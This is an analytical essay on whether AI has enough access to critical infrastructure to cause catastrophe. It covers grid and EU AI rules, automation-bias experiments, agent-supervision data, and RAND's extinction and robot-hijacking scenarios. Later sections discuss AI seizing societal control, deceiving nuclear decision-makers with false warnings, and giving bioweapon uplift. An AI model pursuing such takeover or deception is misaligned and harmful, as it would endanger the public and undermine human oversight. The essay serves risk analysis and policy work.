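The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which set security rules for the grid. In the United States, the standards are binding once the federal energy regulator approves them, and companies that break them can face large fines.

NERC's standards cover only part of the electricity system. *NERC CIP and Cloud Services* (Mix, 2024) explains that they generally apply to lines of 100 kilovolts and above and to larger power stations, but not to local distribution. Chattanooga's automatic switches and the chargers for Octopus customers' cars are on the local side. Even on the high-voltage grid, most of the CIP requirements cover a computer system only if it could affect the grid within 15 minutes. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* describes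 this test as whether the system has a real-time connection to equipment such as a circuit breaker.

The CIP standards neither allow nor forbid AI, because almost all of them were drafted before generative AI became important. Tom Alrich, a blogger who specialises in these standards, writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that none of the requirements apply to a language model if an authorised operator acts on its advice, because the model has no direct effect on the grid within 15 minutes.

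Alrich was responding to a discussion among well-known grid security specialists about how to expand the standards to allow AI. Alrich thinks this would mean allowing agents full electronic access to control systems, as if they were employees who had passed a background check and completed their training. Alrich objects that nobody can audit a large language model well enough to know what it will do in every situation, and that its supplier can never be sure it has fixed a fault.

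The objection is a good reason not to give an agent the same access as an employee. But Alrich also writes that the grid needs 100% certainty, which neither people nor ordinary software, such as FirstEnergy's alarms, can provide. It would be better to compare an agent's rate of serious errors with that of the operators and software it would replace, though nobody knows that rate for agents in control rooms.

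Other binding NERC standards require companies to staff the main grid control rooms with certified human operators, though these operators don't have to approve every action, as ERCOT's dispatch software shows.

The CIP standards also keep some AI out by accident. They require companies to identify and protect particular electronic devices, and a cloud service has no fixed device to identify. NERC (2024) acknowledged that companies therefore can't comply with the standards if they use the cloud for some grid control systems. The most capable language models mostly run in the cloud, so this keeps them out of those systems too. A company could still run a smaller model on its own servers.

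NERC is now removing this obstacle. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026) describes a parallel set of standards, the 100-series, which would permit cloud use with appropriate controls and leave room for new technologies. Companies could choose which of their systems to place under the new standards. NERC is making the change partly because suppliers are moving their products to the cloud anyway. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies already run the control centres for their power stations in the cloud, and that a few are growing past 1,500 megawatts, the point at which stricter standards apply.

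In August 2026 the 100-series was still a draft that created no obligations, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) warns that companies with a mix of old and new systems might have to follow two sets of rules at once.

The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs hydroelectric dams, proposed a stricter approach in comments that NERC (2024) collected on the project. It recommended using the cloud to monitor the grid through one-way links but not to control it. That rule would have kept cloud-based AI at the advice-only level whatever its capabilities, whereas the drafters' approach depends on how good each company's controls are.

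AI doesn't seem to be among the industry's main worries. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a NERC survey that ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of 21 security risks, well below supply chains and ransomware. But 43 of the 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks, so the lower rankings may not mean much. NERC also found that a growing share of operational technology lies outside its stricter standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

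### The EU's AI Act and a law in Montana

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules for infrastructure don't apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Utilities and other users must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. These rules don't require a person to approve every action the system takes.

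These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A new regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the latest changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time.

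The delay also gives utilities time to install more AI before the rules apply. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A model that a European water company installs in 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet the rules.

It is also unclear which AI systems count as "safety components". The Act's introductory text lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A supplier of software that schedules pumps could argue that the software isn't a safety component because its purpose is to save electricity, even though a bad schedule could leave a town without water.

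In the United States, the first version of Montana's Right to Compute Act would have required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to switch it back to human control. The version that became law in 2025 requires only a risk management policy, which the operator can write after deploying the system.

Suppose the invented water utility wants to let its night-pumping software act without approval. The rules would affect it as follows:

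| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 principles for operational technology | Advisory | Recommends keeping a person in the loop and a way back to manual control |
| 2026 guidance on agents | Advisory | Recommends against it, if the software is an agent and the task isn't low-risk |
| NERC's CIP standards | Binding | None, because they don't cover water |
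| EU AI Act | Binding, but not yet applicable to this use | Would require oversight and a way to stop the software, if it counts as a safety component |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Binding | Would require a risk management policy, if the utility were in Montana |

None of these rules would currently prevent an American water utility from going ahead. It may still decide not to because its managers are cautious or its insurer objects.

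### Why people approve bad advice

Much of this guidance relies on people to check what AI proposes. Alrich sees no security problem with AI advice in control rooms unless an operator trusts AI enough to follow it blindly, and thinks employing anyone that naive would be a much bigger problem for the industry. But in experiments, well-trained people have also followed bad advice from machines they had good reason to trust.

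In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and signaled when to respond, and the others monitored the gauges without help. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

When the aid failed to mention an event that needed a response, students using the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with only 3% for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted those recommendations.

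Control room operators could make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. In an error of commission, they carry out a bad recommendation. Requiring human approval can prevent only errors of commission, because in an error of omission the AI has made no recommendation for anyone to review.

Students have no flying experience and little to lose, so the researchers also tested professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made some of the automation fail without warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although their displays showed what had gone wrong. The simulator also gave a false engine fire warning that the other engine readings contradicted. Every pilot who received the warning shut down the engine,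 and some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

The false fire warning somewhat exaggerates the problem. An airliner can fly with one engine off, while a real fire could kill everyone on board, so ignoring a fire warning is riskier than shutting down an engine. The missed failures are stronger evidence, because the pilots had no such reason to ignore the displays.

In a more recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

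| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the software's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. This is a risk for a utility that replaces retiring operators with people who have never run the station by hand, because its results would look the same as before until the software made a mistake.

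These experiments are good evidence that human approval often fails, but their error rates don't transfer directly to a water utility. Experimenters have to fit several machine errors into a session of a few hours, whereas an operator might see one bad recommendation in ten days and be even less prepared for it. On the other hand, an operator has more time than a pilot with a fire warning, knows the equipment well, and can ask a colleague.

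Training can make people check automated advice more carefully. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though this didn't completely remove the risk of trusting it too much. A utility could do the same training cheaply with a simulator and a few deliberately bad recommendations.

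There is much less evidence about grid operators themselves. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed a method for measuring how far grid experts trust a machine-learning assistant and how much work it creates for them. In a real-time simulation, a neural network recommends responses while the expert works out what would happen if a line or a power station failed, which is called contingency analysis. This setting is right for testing automation bias, but the researchers discussed findings from a single pilot participant, mainly about the usability of an early version of the assistant, so the work doesn't provide an error rate.

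### How people supervise AI agents

The best data on supervision outside the laboratory come from companies that sell coding agents. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because a careful user and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and two users each reject 70, for an approval rate of 93%. The careful user rejects all ten harmful requests and 60 others that looked doubtful. The careless one rejects 70 at random and probably catches at most one harmful request.

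Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. The increase was gradual, which suggests that users slowly came to trust the agent, though some may have taken a while to change the default settings.

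Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic thinks experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when it went wrong.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but the study doesn't show that experienced users stepped in at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. They also interrupted when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also give Claude harder jobs that go wrong more often. Judging whether they supervise better would require knowing how many harmful actions they failed to stop.

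Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps less when the work is harder, probably because there are too many to check. The same thing happened at the invented utility as the number of recommendations grew.

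Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000 in the sample, seemed impossible to undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually less serious than burning out a pump.

The data have other weaknesses. Claude itself classified the actions, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually run the code to see if it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't. A grid operator can't test opening a circuit breaker this way, because customers could lose power. Anthropic acknowledges that people may supervise agents differently in fields where checking is harder.

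In the coding tool Cursor, an automated reviewer checks the actions that other safeguards haven't already cleared, and blocks around 4% of them. The agent then often finds a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user. Fewer interruptions might make people take each one more seriously. But the company's figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches, and a reviewer that missed all of them could have the same block rate.

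### Safeguards that don't depend on attention

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. It argues that such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene when it matters. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the experiments suggest that compulsory approval would often fail to stop bad actions.

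Monitoring works only if people notice a problem while they still have time to act. A programmer can stop a coding agent halfway through a task and restore yesterday's files, but the final cascade of the 2003 blackout was too fast for anyone to interrupt. The monitor also needs independent information, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked once their alarms failed.

Hard limits and interlocks work even when no one is paying attention. The invented utility receives one harmful recommendation every ten days, or about 36 a year. If operators followed 65% of them, as the students did, about 24 would take effect. If the pump's controller also rejected any threshold outside a safe range, and this blocked 90% of the harmful recommendations, about four a year would reach the operators, who would follow two or three of them.

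In this example the limit does far more good than the operators, but it can't replace them, because it blocks only what engineers thought of in advance. A threshold of two metres may be safe on an ordinary night but disastrous during a drought, when the utility needs every litre in the tank, and only someone who knows about the drought would object. Human approval is therefore most useful for rare decisions that depend on the wider situation, and least useful for routine changes that operators review a hundred times a shift.

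| Safeguard | Needs a person's attention? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Yes, each time | People stop checking when the advice is usually good |
| Monitoring and interrupting | Yes, throughout | Damage can happen too fast or stay invisible |
| Hard limits in software | No | Someone can change the limits, and harm can happen within them |
| Mechanical interlocks | No | They prevent only the dangerous state their designers had in mind |

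People still have to maintain the safeguards in the last two rows. An engineer may widen a limit that keeps blocking useful changes, and a pressure switch that nobody has tested for ten years may not work.

Human approval of AI's actions gives little support to Eisikovits's premise, because a person who approves nearly everything has in practice given the AI autonomous access. But critics can't conclude from the failure of approval that nothing restrains AI where limits and interlocks are in place.

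### What operators would have to publish

A utility reveals very little about safety by saying that a human is in the loop. It would need to publish, for each AI system, which settings the system can change, which changes need approval, and what limits apply if approval fails. It would also need to publish how many proposals each operator receives per shift, how long the operator spends on each, and how many the operator rejects. A rejection rate near zero and a review time of a few seconds per proposal would together suggest that approval had become a formality.

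The most useful figure would be the share of bad recommendations that operators catch. Real errors may be too rare to measure this, but a utility could plant bad recommendations, as airport security tests its staff by showing fake weapons on X-ray screens. The control system would intercept a planted recommendation before it reached the pump. One test a week would give a utility 52 results a year, enough to distinguish operators who catch 90% of errors from those who catch 60%. The tests would also help keep operators alert.

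Errors of omission need a different test, in which the AI gives no alert during a simulated fault and the utility measures how long operators take to notice the fault. Utilities should also report how often limits and interlocks stopped an AI system's command, and how long staff ran the equipment by hand in their last drill.

Utilities would have reasons to resist publishing this information. A public list of which AI systems can change which settings would help attackers, and no utility wants to be the first to reveal that its operators missed a third of the errors planted to test them. A regulator could collect the details in confidence and publish only the rates at which operators miss planted errors. New York's twice-yearly reports on AI would be an obvious place to start.

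If operators still caught 90% of planted errors after two years of good advice, human approval would deserve much more confidence than the experiments justify. If they caught only 35%, as the students did, regulators should require the same hard limits and interlocks for a system that needs approval as for one that acts under supervision.

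## How much access would be enough for a catastrophe

Rules and human approval may not keep AI away from a utility's equipment, but Eisikovits claimed only that AI lacks access to "sufficient parts" of critical infrastructure. How much access would be sufficient depends on the kind of catastrophe. An AI system would need to control a large chemical industry, probably for years, to make the planet too hot for anyone to live on, but it might be able to help start a nuclear war by giving one false warning to the right person.

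### Three routes to extinction

In May 2025, the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the four conditions for extinction. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left any lasting group of survivors.

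The first scenario was nuclear war. Even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Burning the places with the most fuel would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The second was a pandemic. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. They couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk and didn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

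The third was malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. Extra carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but factories can make far more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole earth uninhabitable for people. The authors called this "a true extinction threat" but were unsure what AI would contribute.

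Three scenarios could disprove the team's hypothesis but not prove it, because an AI system might use another method or combine several. The geoengineering scenario arguably did disprove it. Eisikovits's premise is also strongest in that scenario, because an AI system would need many factories, with their suppliers and shipping, and would have to hide them from international monitoring. No AI system has nearly that much access.

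The authors concluded that extinction could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios, and that AI would need all four capabilities to cause it. But Eisikovits counts events on the scale of COVID-19 and Hiroshima as catastrophes, and those could require much less.

| What AI would need for extinction | Would it need this for a catastrophe that most people survive? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No, because a malfunction could do the damage or a person could supply the aim |
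| Control of key physical systems | Only for some kinds of catastrophe |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Only if the damage takes long enough for people to stop it |
| The ability to keep running without people | No, because the damage could be over before the AI system shuts down |

Vermeer wrote that a nuclear war started by AI would be "cataclysmic" even though some people would survive. So the finding that nuclear weapons probably can't cause extinction doesn't support Eisikovits.

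### Control before killing

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply to the study, the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI system had taken control of society, the reply argued, it could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

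This is a good objection to the study's conclusions about extinction. An AI system in lasting control wouldn't have to hide a chemical programme or hurry to reach isolated villages. It could also keep people working in its power stations until it had robots to replace them.

But the objection doesn't show that an AI system could take control with little access. The Dutch surrendered within five days of a German invasion, with enemy troops already in much of the country. The figure of 0.01% doesn't count the army that made further resistance seem pointless. An AI system would need an equivalent force, such as soldiers or robots that obeyed it, and the communications to direct them. It would also have to stay in control. The German occupation ended after five years because countries that Germany didn't control kept fighting.

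A reader of the article objected that losing control to an AI system wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as in past genocides. That is true, but it again assumes that people carry out the orders. An AI system that took control this way would need to cause fewer deaths than in RAND's scenarios, but it would need much wider and longer-lasting access.

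People might also grant that access themselves. Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study, has since worked with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how AI could erode human agency over time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear sign that this is happening. It would resemble the water utility's gradual handover, but across a whole society. How much access people had granted would then matter less than whether they could still take it back.

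### Two blackouts and what limited them

Even the largest infrastructure failures have been ordinary disasters, far short of a catastrophe. On 23 December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attacks started within 30 minutes of one another and cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

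The attackers also tried to make the blackout last. They wiped computers, disabled the devices that passed commands to substations, scheduled back-up power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* (Kessler, 2016) reports that the companies switched to manual operation and most customers had electricity again in less than six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer. Still, SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low because the blackout was short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers.

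The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was far larger, and no attack caused it. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces it to several interacting voltage problems. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada disconnected. As more generators disconnected, the voltage rose, causing protective equipment to disconnect still others. Within 20 seconds, Spain had lost about 2,000 megawatts of wind and solar power. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

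Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, started as planned but couldn't stop the collapse. It works well when there is too little power, but here the voltage was too high, and cutting off customers tends to raise it further by leaving lines lightly loaded. Spanish operators also had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on manually, which was too slow. About 42% of its capacity was still disconnected when the collapse began.

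The 2025 Iberian blackout affected about 60 million people, according to FAU (2025), a German university. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites eight reported deaths. It also compares deaths that week with the number expected, and estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the two days after the blackout, particularly among women aged 85 and over. The uncertainty is large, from 28 to 300, and the paper found no clear increase in Portugal.

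| Blackout | Affected | Duration | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Under six hours for most | None in CISA's account |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 60 million people | Around ten hours | Eight reported, and an estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain |

As in the 2003 blackout, the protective equipment that spread the Iberian failure probably also kept it short, because it saved most generators and lines from damage.

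A grid that has shut down completely is hard to restart, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators begin with the few stations that can start unaided, such as some hydroelectric plants, or import power from a neighbouring country. They connect a station to a line and some customers, keep supply and demand equal, and expand this small network until they can join it to others.

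Spain used both methods. Power from France reached a substation at Hernani, near the border, at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025). Some early attempts to restart power stations failed, but Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored soon after midnight, and Spain's at 04:00.

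By Eisikovits's figure, COVID-19 killed about 42,000 times as many people as the blackout in Spain is estimated to have killed. If deaths rose in direct proportion to a blackout's length, the Spanish blackout would have had to last 48 years to kill as many people as COVID-19. In reality, deaths would rise much faster, because a city can survive on stored water, food and generator fuel for ten hours but not for ten weeks. A blackout could become a catastrophe if people couldn't restart the grid until long after these supplies had run out.

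### Equipment that takes years to replace

Damage to large power transformers could have that effect. These machines change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 of each design on average (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*), so a utility usually can't borrow an identical one.

pv magazine (2026) reports that PwC analysts put the wait for new high-capacity units at up to four years, and Power Magazine reports a wait of more than two years for large units. Waits are long partly because data centre operators compete with power companies for the same factory slots.

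These are waiting times for ordinary orders. After a disaster, a government could send the next available transformers to the worst-hit region, and utilities could use spares or route power around the gaps. An attacker would therefore have to ruin many transformers in places where the remaining lines couldn't carry the load.

Software can damage heavy equipment. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by using a computer to open and close its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. In December 2016, hackers attacked Ukraine's grid again and shut down a transmission substation. The security firm Dragos thinks they also meant to disable protective equipment so that physical damage could follow, but this part failed.

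The year after, Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* estimated that attackers using the same malware at many sites at once could cause blackouts of hours or possibly a few days, "not weeks or more". This is more reassuring about that malware and the attackers of 2017 than about a future AI system that could learn the protective equipment at dozens of different substations, though no AI system has yet caused lasting damage at even one.

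Manual operation is the other limit that could disappear. The Ukrainian companies could restore power despite damaged control systems because they had staff who knew how to run the grid manually. But the invented water utility had lost most of the staff who could run it that way.

### Many failures with one cause

Spain could also borrow power from France because the French grid was still working. That kind of help depends on failures staying separate.

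In an invented example, a country has 50 electricity utilities, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail on the same day is:

C(50, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(50 − *k*)

Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* utilities out of 50. Adding the results for every *k* from 10 to 50 gives the chance that ten or more fail together, about 7 in 100 billion. The country could expect this about once in 38 million years.

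Now suppose that all 50 utilities run the same control software, and that a hidden fault in it has a 1% chance of stopping them all on any given day. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is now 1%, about 140 million times what it was before. Each utility is as reliable as before, and the country still averages half a failure a day, so a regulator who inspected the utilities one at a time would see no difference.

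Two more arrangements, also with invented numbers, lie between these extremes. In one, each utility has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and a shared fault has a 0.1% chance of stopping them all. In the other, five suppliers each serve ten utilities, and each supplier's software has its own 1% chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Chance that ten or more fail on a given day | Chance that all 50 fail on a given day |
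|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 7 in 100 billion | Practically zero |
| A tenth of the risk shared | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five suppliers | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared fault | 1% | 1% |

Sharing even a tenth of the risk makes a mass failure about 14 million times more likely than if all the failures were independent. Having five suppliers instead of one makes losing ten utilities more likely, because any of five faults could cause it, but almost eliminates the chance of losing all 50. A country worried about catastrophe should prefer five suppliers, because the 40 working utilities could send crews, parts and electricity to the other ten. Having five suppliers wouldn't help if they had all built their products on the same language model.

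Access to many utilities can therefore come through one connection. An AI system with permission to send updates to a supplier's customers could reach all of them, as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers. An inventory might list this as a single connection to an office network. Stopping 50 utilities for a day would still be closer in scale to the Iberian blackout than to a pandemic. To cause a catastrophe, the shared fault would also have to ruin equipment or prevent a restart.

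Robots could be another way to cause lasting damage. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a later RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that an attacker could take over huge numbers of robots through one shared flaw. In its scenario, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping. Repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced the people who knew how to do them.

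This scenario weakens the argument that AI can't do much physical harm without people's help. It assumes AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, along with large numbers of agile, dexterous robots. The authors acknowledge that experts disagree about when such AI might arrive. They recommend designing robots for particular jobs, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner, for example, would be much less useful to an attacker than a hijacked humanoid.

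### Nuclear command

An AI system could do the most harm with the least access in nuclear command. The American president alone can order the launch of hundreds of weapons far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AI system that could change what the president believed could therefore cause a launch without controlling the weapons.

RAND's extinction study covers three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision. AI could deceive the people who decide, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. It could also gain unauthorised control of the weapons systems, if future safeguards were weak. The Observatory points out that the study treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, though not as likely causes of extinction.

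In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. It was a statement of intent, not backed by a treaty or inspections.

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

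The 2026 agreement, as Bessent described it, covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement but sets a weaker requirement. A general who reads an AI system's summary and signs an order is involved in the decision but may not control it. Neither agreement limits the advice that AI may give. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further. It promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision, though later administrations can change that policy.

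Advice could matter a great deal even if a person always made the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 0.1%.

Then engineers add AI that cuts false alarms to one every 100,000 days, or about 270 years. The chance that an alarm is real rises to 9%, so ten out of eleven alarms are still false. But people follow bad advice even from much less reliable machines, and the officer on duty, who may have only minutes to decide, has probably never seen this one make a mistake.

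Petrov doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and a real first strike would probably have involved many more. An AI summary that gave only a verdict and a confidence level could have hidden the number of missiles from him. American commanders also expect satellites and radar to agree before believing a warning. This protection depends on the two sources being independent, so it would be much weaker if a single AI system interpreted both.

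Commanders would also consider whether an enemy had any reason to attack, and in a calm period most would suspect a malfunction. The danger is greater in a crisis, when an attack seems plausible and leaders are already afraid of acting too late. There is no public evidence that AI now gives this kind of advice to anyone who can order a launch. But AI would need very little access to give such advice, and an inventory of power stations and water pumps wouldn't include that access. AI could therefore help start a nuclear war even if Eisikovits's premise is true.

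### Harm that needs no access to infrastructure

An AI system could help someone make a biological weapon without being connected to any infrastructure. It would supply information through a chat window, and a person would do the physical work. This is the advice-only access described in the pumping station example. Axios includes help with biological and chemical weapons in one of the two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts.

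The person still needs skill, equipment and materials, and has to avoid attracting attention. Early evidence suggested that AI added little. In a RAND experiment published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack using the internet, and some also had a language model. The two groups' plans didn't differ significantly in viability. But the models in that experiment are far out of date. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to people with only basic technical training.

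Neither result measures how much more likely a real attack has become, because a written plan isn't a working weapon and a company may add safeguards as a precaution. A better test would compare how well beginners do safe laboratory work of similar difficulty with and without AI.

RAND's extinction scenario requires much more of AI than this, including capable robots or human helpers and some way to reach isolated survivors. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 wouldn't require any of that, because a pathogen spreads by itself once it is infectious enough. Eisikovits uses COVID-19 as an example of catastrophic damage, so the premise that a catastrophe requires control of critical infrastructure is false by one of the essay's own standards.

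A chatbot can contribute more to such an attack than a textbook could, because it can answer follow-up questions and work out why an experiment failed. If that help makes the difference between failure and success, disconnecting AI from every pump and power station would not prevent the attack. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, suppliers can check who is ordering materials, and health agencies can look for unusual outbreaks, as Vermeer recommends. These measures would be just as necessary if AI had no access to infrastructure.
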